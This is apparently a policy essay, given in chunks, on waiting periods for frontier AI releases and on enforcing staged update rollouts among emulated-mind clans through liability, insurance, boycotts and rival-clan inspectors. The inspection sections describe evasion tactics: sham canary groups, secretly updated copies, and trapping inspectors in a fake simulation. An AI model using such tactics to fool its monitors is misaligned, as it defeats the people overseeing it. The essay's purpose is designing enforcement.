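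Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy promised openness and safety efforts that matched those of rivals, but it bound the company much less than the old one. Anthropic described the change as a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied giving in to market pressure. Even by that account, Anthropic clearly relaxed a voluntary rule partly because of what its competitors were doing.

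Kaplan's statement goes further than Gan's model supports. In the model, a laboratory that slows down alone still achieves 27% of what a common rule would, but it bears the whole commercial cost and most of the benefit goes to others.

The commercial cost of the 14-day wait may be small. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). But the shares had fallen the week before, and a few hours of trading are weak evidence of the announcement's effect.

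Amodei also thinks that caution can spread through competition. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect is usually good, but warns that applicants may cite a practice just to fit in. He adds that a leading company draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety. Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough, since one careless company could put everyone at risk.

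OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI wants the whole industry to share these standards so that a company that ignores safety can't force careful companies to keep up.

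To agree on a limit, companies need a shared measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. InfoQ gives his figures for its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for later models. Companies could agree not to go below a certain figure until they had better monitoring. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as long as the limits can move and nobody has set the first one. By contrast, a company can check from the first day whether it is complying with a 14-day wait.

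### The charge that rules protect incumbents

When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Critics made that accusation again in November, and InfoQ quotes people who compared the company to someone who goes through a gate and then locks it.

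The most detailed version of this objection came from David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House. Amodei had written that his proposals would fall entirely or mostly on the leading companies. Sacks replied that draft legislation Anthropic was circulating in Congress would cover any model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The largest models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the California and New York laws set the line at 10^26. By his account, the draft also counts training that a company adds to somebody else's model, so a start-up that adjusted a freely available model could have to pay for audits and outside evaluators. A large company can easily afford these fixed costs, but a small one may not be able to.

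If Sacks describes the draft correctly, this is a good objection to its threshold, and legislators could address most of it by moving the threshold to 10^26 or above. The objection is weaker against the waiting period itself, because a wait that applies only to markedly more capable models mainly slows the leading companies. A company two generations behind would have few such models and might catch up slightly.

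The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had raised a different worry in June, quoted in another post by Willison (2026): the leading company can increase its lead by keeping its best model for its own research. He suggested that a company that really wanted to slow self-improvement should give others access to its top model and stop using it for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But rivals could use that model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. His suggestion would do more to spread power than to slow development, and Howard says he does not want to slow it.

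Drug regulation can also favour large companies, because few small ones can pay for a large phase 3 trial, and many sell or license their drugs to a bigger firm before that point. Congress has kept the trial requirement anyway. A rule that favours large companies can still protect the public, so evidence that Anthropic would benefit from the wait does not settle whether the wait is a good idea.

### Why some rules held

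These cases differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and three are only months old or less. The table shows the main differences.

| Rule | Can outsiders see a breach? | Penalty | Who has to follow it | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care's pollution code | Only by analysing emissions data | None in the early years | Members of the association | None | Members did no better than other firms |
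| Phased drug trials | Yes, when the drug goes on sale | Seizure, court orders, prosecution | Everyone who sells in the country | About 10 years | Companies wait |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Yes, when the model goes on sale | None stated | One company | 13 days | OpenAI waited |
| White House Accord | Only through auditors | None | Six companies | None | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Only with access to the company | None | One company | 14 days | Too early to tell |

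Drug companies wait about ten years, so a delay evidently doesn't have to be short. They can wait that long because their competitors have to wait too. The length of the delay matters much more to a company that waits alone. OpenAI accepted a 13-day delay under government pressure and immediately said it did not want this to become normal. Anthropic chose a 14-day delay and left the 60 to 90 days to a law that would also bind its rivals.

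Penalties seem to matter a good deal, but they work only when somebody can detect a breach. New York's garages were all under the same law and could lose their licences, yet competition still made them slightly more lenient, because an inspector could rarely tell a false pass from a real one. Selling an unapproved drug is much easier to detect. If detection is good enough, a modest penalty may be enough. Amodei would also keep ordinary liability law alongside any new rules, so that a company that followed the rules could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is insufficient on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

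Rules are easiest to apply to every company at the point of sale. A foreign drug company that wants American customers has to follow American rules, wherever its laboratories are. A government could control the sale of AI models in the same way, as the GPT-5.6 episode suggests. But a ban on sales wouldn't stop a company from using a new model in its own research. Developers outside the country may not follow the rule either. Lifland doubts that slowing down American companies alone could make the risk very small. He thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.

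A company could break a waiting period on internal research without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic acknowledged the general problem in a June post about a possible pause in AI development, quoted by Olson and Schechner (2026). It wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever carried on while others paused could inherit the lead. Amodei's proposed evaluators would be better placed to notice, because they would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee and could check whether a new model was already helping to build the next one.

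## How staged exposure could be enforced among clans

A clan could break a rule on staged exposure faster than any AI company could break a waiting period, because a new saved state can reach all of the clan's short-lived copies in about a minute and a half. Whoever enforces the rule must either see inside the clan's computers or make its failures expensive enough that it chooses to stage exposure. The clan's own members, courts and insurers, other clans, and governments could each try to enforce the rule.

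### Discipline inside a clan

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. Clan members would borrow money together, be liable for each other's debts and bargain jointly over wages. Hanson also thinks two emulations could read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states. The accountants' treasurers could use this to learn how the canary group was doing and why a manager was in a hurry.

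When a clan shares its debts, a careless division has more to lose. In the earlier example, a fault does harm worth 40 days of output to the accountants and 60 to everyone else. A separate firm worth 50 days would skip a ten-day canary window, because the window would use up half a day of output and save the firm only 0.4. Now suppose the accountants make up a tenth of a clan worth 500 days of their output. The clan can pay for all the harm, so staging saves it 0.8 days, and the treasurers will insist on it. This protection fails if the fault is in something every division uses, because the harm then grows with the clan.

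Reputation adds to the pressure. Hanson expects people to know each leading clan by one name, such as John. If John's accountants filed false returns, clients might also avoid John's auditors, who never took the training package. *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* describes how European merchant communes punished members who cheated outsiders, to protect the commune's reputation. This let strangers trade without a strong central court. Growing trade eventually undermined the system, and state courts that held individuals responsible gradually replaced it.

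Among clans, this pressure works only if outsiders hear about failures, and clan members may prefer to keep quiet. Hanson expects clans to discourage arguments between members, and he thinks nepotism would be a worse problem than it is in families today. A canary accountant who reported that the new shortcut was making her careless would be starting an argument with someone almost identical to her. A manager who wanted a quick release could use the clan's disapproval of arguments to keep her quiet. Outsiders would also have little reason to believe a clan that certified its own canary windows.

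Self-governing clans may not exist. According to an Econlib commentary on Hanson's book, robot-like emulations would instead belong to their human owners' teams. The owner would then have the debts and the reputation, so any rule on staged exposure would have to bind the owner.

### Liability and insurance

Clients and lenders who lose money because of a bad update can sue, though the clan can pay only what it owns. Hanson points out that archived copies can show what someone knew and intended. A judge in an emulation court could start a copy of the manager from the morning of the release and ask her why she skipped the canary group.

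*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take on risky activities too often and take too little care. They also have little reason to insure themselves, because seven tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses they could never have paid. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which lose nothing more if a harm grows beyond the point where it would bankrupt them.

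The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where someone who took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause. Suppose all the harm falls on outsiders and is more than the clan can pay. A fault has a 1% chance, and a ten-day window catches half of all faults. Under strict liability, a fault that slips through still ruins the clan, so staging is worthwhile only if the clan has at least 100 days of output to lose. Under negligence, a clan that staged owes nothing for the faults it missed, so staging is worthwhile with only 50 days of output to lose. But a court then has to decide how long a proper window is. In a blog post, *Foom Liability*, Hanson recommends strict liability for AI that rapidly improves itself because proper care is so hard to judge.

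Compulsory insurance makes a poor clan pay for more of the harm it might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. His expected liability is $1,000, but if he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful he is, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 instead of $100.

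Suppose the accountants are again a separate firm worth 50 days of output, and the law makes them insure against the 60 days of harm to outsiders. A fair premium is 0.6 days per update if they skip the canary window and 0.12 if they keep it. Staging then saves 0.48 days of premium and 0.32 days of their own expected losses, for a total of 0.8 days, which is more than the half day it costs.

But if the insurer can't tell whether a clan staged its exposure, the premium stays the same and staging saves the clan only 0.32 days. Without insurance, when a fault would have taken everything the clan had, staging saved it 0.4 days. Compulsory cover could therefore make clans less careful unless somebody inspects them. The insurer has a good reason to inspect, but the law may have to require clans to allow it.

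*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s and that many victims could not collect what courts had awarded them. Owners of large fleets shielded their assets by dividing the fleets into companies with two or three cabs each. They also borrowed heavily against their medallions (operating licences worth about $275,000 each) so that lenders would have the first claim. LoPucki's *The essential structure of judgment proofing* finds that in virtually all such schemes, one company runs the risky business and another owns the assets. A clan could have one company employ the accountants and another own their computers and saved states.

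A court could make everyone descended from the same scan liable. A clan could not escape this liability by setting up new companies, because that would not change anyone's ancestry. Courts might be able to trace that ancestry, since Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of how they were copied. Shavell finds that making a related party liable improves care most when that party can see what the other is doing, as the rest of a clan usually could.

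Borrowing is harder to deal with. In Che and Spier's example, a cab owner has a $300 medallion and will earn $200. An accident would cost its victims $1,000, and $18 worth of effort cuts the chance of one from 20% to 10%. If the owner has borrowed $300 and the lender is paid before any victims, he still has $200 to lose, so the effort is worth $20 to him, and he makes it. If he has borrowed against the $200 as well, he has nothing to lose and doesn't make the effort.

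If victims were paid before lenders, which seems fairer, the lender would charge about 11% interest. The owner would then have only $167 at stake, so the effort would be worth just $16.70. Che and Spier would instead pay lenders first up to a fixed limit, then victims, then any remaining debt to lenders. For a clan, the limit might be the cost of its computers.

Some harm would exceed any clan's assets and any insurance policy. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and broader punitive damages to deter catastrophes that nobody can insure. Hanson would charge extra for near misses, using the formula

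D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages, H is the harm, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. His list includes deception and a great change in the AI's values. For a clan, it could also include a missing canary group. If M is one day of output and F is 2, a fault that did five days of harm with two warning signs would cost the clan 24 days. A clan worth 50 days can pay that, so it has a reason to be careful long before it causes a catastrophe.

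Insurers can fail too. If fifty clans rent the same arithmetic module, one bad update to the module brings fifty claims at once.

### Norms among a thousand clans

Other clans could refuse to deal with a clan that skipped its canary windows. They would see less than an insurer does, mainly the work the clan sells and whatever it publishes about itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when AI companies would keep a shared standard of care in spite of competition. In their model, a company cooperates if

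p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability that the other company cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it breaks the standard while the other keeps it, and d if both break it. Cooperation becomes more likely if companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from cooperating together (a), lose less by cooperating alone (a higher b), gain less by cheating (a lower c), or suffer more when everybody cheats (a lower d).

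For a clan, let p be the share of its rivals that it expects to stage. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance and would cost the clan 100 days of output, while a ten-day window costs half a day and catches 80% of faults. Two days' worth of business moves from a clan that waits to rivals that don't. The average results in days of output are:

| | Rivals stage | Rivals skip |
|---|---|---|
| The clan stages | −0.7 | −2.7 |
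| The clan skips | +1 | −1 |

Every clan does better if they all stage than if they all skip. But whatever its rivals do, a clan gains 1.7 days by skipping, so trust alone cannot sustain the norm. Suppose the clans that stage also boycott any clan they catch skipping. Let B be the average number of days a skipper would lose if every other clan joined the boycott, allowing for the chance that nobody notices, and let p be the share of other clans that a clan expects to stage. Staging is then the better choice if p × B is more than 1.7. If B is 4, a clan will stage when it expects at least 43% of the others to do so. If B is 2, it needs to expect 85%. If clans notice only one breach in ten, a skipper that is caught has to lose 40 days to a full boycott for B to be 4.

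Hanson's thousand leading clans meet some of these conditions. They would know each other well and already discriminate against less common clans, so they could probably organise a boycott. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues note makes cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress could make a race more like a single contest. This may be less of a problem for emulations, who live about 83 subjective years while the economy doubles, but it would still be one for a release that decided who kept a market.

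Other conditions look worse. Close rivals gain more from cheating, and clans in the same trade would often be close rivals. Companies may also disagree about whether someone has broken a vague agreement, such as "test carefully". A specific rule like "give it to 10,000 copies for a subjective year" leaves little to argue about. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up gradually so that nobody risks much at any one step. Clans might first publish their release dates, then their canary results, and later let visitors in.

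A clan could get around the norm by running a canary group for show and ignoring the results. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, and a coalition could excuse its own members' violations while boycotting a rival on a pretext. Econlib's *State, Clan, and Liberty*, a review of the legal historian Mark Weiner's work on kinship societies, notes that a quarrel between members of two clans can escalate.

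A public authority might help. Askell and colleagues mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally think it has been more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. But Masten and Prufer (2014) find that the existence of courts weakens community enforcement. Both could be true if a regulator strengthens a norm by punishing clans that ignore a boycott, but weakens it by giving clans a reason to leave all punishment to the state.

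### Inspectors from rival clans

Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit copying, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Any hidden copy would break a limit on copying, but a staging rule would be easier to enforce because staging matters mainly for copies who work for clients, and clients can tell an inspector whom they hired. A large hidden workforce would also need electricity and cooling, which Hanson expects to cost about as much as renting the hardware.

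Shulman proposes a way for states that distrust each other to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Each side contributes copies from its own lineage to a joint monitoring team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members can examine the data coming in. Each member can raise the alarm independently. Messages to the outside are public and kept short so that nobody can hide a code in them. The states regularly reset the inspectors to earlier saved versions, which erases any secrets they have learned. Each side can then let the other's inspectors in without giving away information that would help in an attack.

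A similar team could verify the accountants' canary window in five steps:

1. Before the release, the clan registers a digital fingerprint of the update and a list of the copies who will get it first.
2. The inspectors compare the list with the clan's copying records and pick other accountants at random to check that they are still on the old state.
3. They watch the canary group until the window ends and compare its errors with those of the other accountants.
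4. They publish whether the clan kept the window and whether the canary group passed.
5. The clan releases the update or goes back to the old state, and the inspectors return to their own saved states.

The inspectors can check a random sample instead of all million accountants. If the clan had secretly given the update to 10,000 of the 990,000 who should be waiting, a random sample of 500 from those 990,000 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If one check takes ten minutes and an inspector from each of three clans examines the whole sample, each inspector needs about 83 hours.

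Inspectors who run at 1,000 times human speed, as the accountants do, can finish an inspection in five minutes by the clock. If the inspectors ran at human speed, the accountants would live nine and a half years before the inspection ended. By then the clan could have updated everyone, taken the extra business and restored the old state. Slow inspectors could study recordings afterwards, but they couldn't stop a release. Since the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to her speed, a fast inspector costs about as much as one accountant. She also has to run near the accountants. Hanson calculates that emulations at this speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay.

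Regularly restoring inspectors works poorly for long windows, because an inspector who forgets everything each day can't notice an accountant growing careless over a year. It would be better to restore the inspectors only when the window ends and to keep a public record of the tricks that earlier teams discovered.

Hanson has similar ideas that could protect the accountants' clients. Police could send short-lived copies to study private information and report only violations of the law. Two emulations could also send copies into a "safe" that returns a single bit, which here would indicate whether the clan kept its window. The copies inside would see the tax files, but nobody outside would learn their contents.

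The clan's cleverest evasion would be to put the inspectors in a convincing simulation of the clan where every accountant was waiting her turn. An open-source program doesn't prevent this if the clan owns the computer it runs on and supplies all its data. The inspectors need their own sealed computer and data from outside the clan, such as electricity use and returns collected directly from clients. If they find a breach, the government can fine the clan, order it to restore the old state or bar it from selling its work.

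### Four objections to public inspection

Jurisdictions might compete for clans by relaxing the rule, as Shulman expects of any costly regulation. Askell and colleagues raise the same worry about AI companies, which can easily relocate. The best reply is to apply the rule to everyone who sells in a city, wherever they keep their saved states. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few big city-states, so few governments would have to agree, and the 15-kilometre limit makes it inconvenient to serve a city from far away. A city would also gain little by skipping the delay. If economies double monthly, waiting a subjective year for every improvement leaves a city's economy only about 0.8% smaller than its rival's. The reply is weaker against a city that trades little and wants the extra growth for its army.

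The second objection is that inspectors copied from one mind will miss the same things. If three inspectors each have a 60% chance of spotting a trick and fail independently, at least one will spot it 94% of the time, compared with 60% if they are identical. Restoring them to the same saved state makes this worse, because a trick that worked once will keep working. A government should therefore choose inspectors at random from several clans, replace their saved states from time to time, and test them with staged violations. Hanson thinks emulations in unusual situations will suspect they are in a simulation and behave especially reliably, so inspectors who knew about the tests would have a reason to take every odd case seriously. Updates to the inspectors would also need to be staged.

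Shulman himself points out the danger of tyranny. A ruler who could make any number of copies with the same loyalties could assign one to watch every other resident. The ruler could use this ability to enforce a liberal constitution or to create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, partly because rulers could run faster than their subjects and fill trusted posts with short-lived copies.

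A government can reduce the danger by letting inspectors report only one fact, giving them no power to alter anyone's mind, and requiring several clans to renew the inspectors' authority regularly. But a ruler who controlled the computers could ignore all these limits, so this objection has no complete answer. It is a good reason to rely on insurers wherever the possible harm is modest, since an insurer can only raise the premium or refuse cover. Leaving the policing to clans also limits freedom. Weiner argues in Cato Unbound that societies in which kin groups discipline their own members undermine personal autonomy.

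Finally, a fixed delay would block urgent repairs. Suppose a repair has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would lose 100 days' output, and watching the repair for a subjective year would catch such a fault 80% of the time. Waiting that year is worthwhile unless the unrepaired problem is causing losses of more than about two days' output per day. If a subjective month, which takes 44 minutes, would catch 40% of such faults, waiting that long is worthwhile unless the problem is causing losses of more than 13 days' output per day. Few problems are that damaging, though thieves copying the accountants' minds might be. The rule should therefore include an emergency exception, but a narrow one, because CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both ended up using their fast paths for routine changes.

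### A sample rule for the accountants

Suppose a city requires every accountancy clan that sells there to release updates as follows. The figures are for a clan of a million accountants running at 1,000 times human speed.

| Copies with the update | Time by the clock | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 minutes | 1 month |
| 100,000 | the next 8 hours | 11 months |
| 950,000 | the next 3 days | about 8 years |
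| All 1,000,000 | from then on | from then on |

If the clan stages an update that raises output by 5%, it gives up about 35 minutes' worth of output in total. With a 1% chance of a fault and an 80% chance of catching it within the first subjective year, staging is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise lose the clan more than about 3.3 days of output. The clan loses no business to competitors by waiting, because they have to wait too.

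Three clans, chosen by lot from outside the accountancy trade, each send an inspector to examine 500 random accountants at each of the first two stages. If any inspector finds a breach or a serious fault, the release pauses while a second team investigates. A clan that stops a release because of its own canary results pays no fine.

The clan carries insurance for 60 days' worth of harm to outsiders until 30 days after the last stage, and the insurer gets the inspectors' results. With the earlier figures, keeping the window cuts a fair premium by at least 0.43 days of output per update, about 18 times the output lost by keeping it.

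**Fines.** A clan that commits a breach pays a fine of three days' output, plus compensation for any harm. If skipping the window would win at most two days' worth of business and inspectors catch nine breaches in ten, a fine of about two and a quarter days' output would be enough to deter it, so three days leaves a margin. To guarantee payment, the clan pledges computers that it keeps using, and the city's claim on them ranks ahead of those of the clan's lenders. A cash deposit would be worse because, where capital earns 2.3% a day, locking up three days' output would cost the clan about 7% of everything it produced.

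Small changes, such as settings, price lists and memos, go to 1,000 accountants first for a subjective day (86 seconds of real time) if they will reach more than 10,000. Without this rule, managers could avoid the main rule by calling a training package a memo.

The clan may send an emergency security repair to 900,000 accountants after the first 44 minutes if it files a reason and keeps the other 100,000 on the old state for the rest of the subjective year. No more than one update in ten may use this exception. The inspectors read the reasons afterwards and can treat a false one as a breach.

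The three-day stage gives human tax inspectors time to query returns. If they find an error that both canary groups missed, 950,000 accountants will have been making it for up to eight subjective years, and the insurer must pay for the corrections. The clan can rebuild from the 50,000 who never took the course and have kept up with their own clients.
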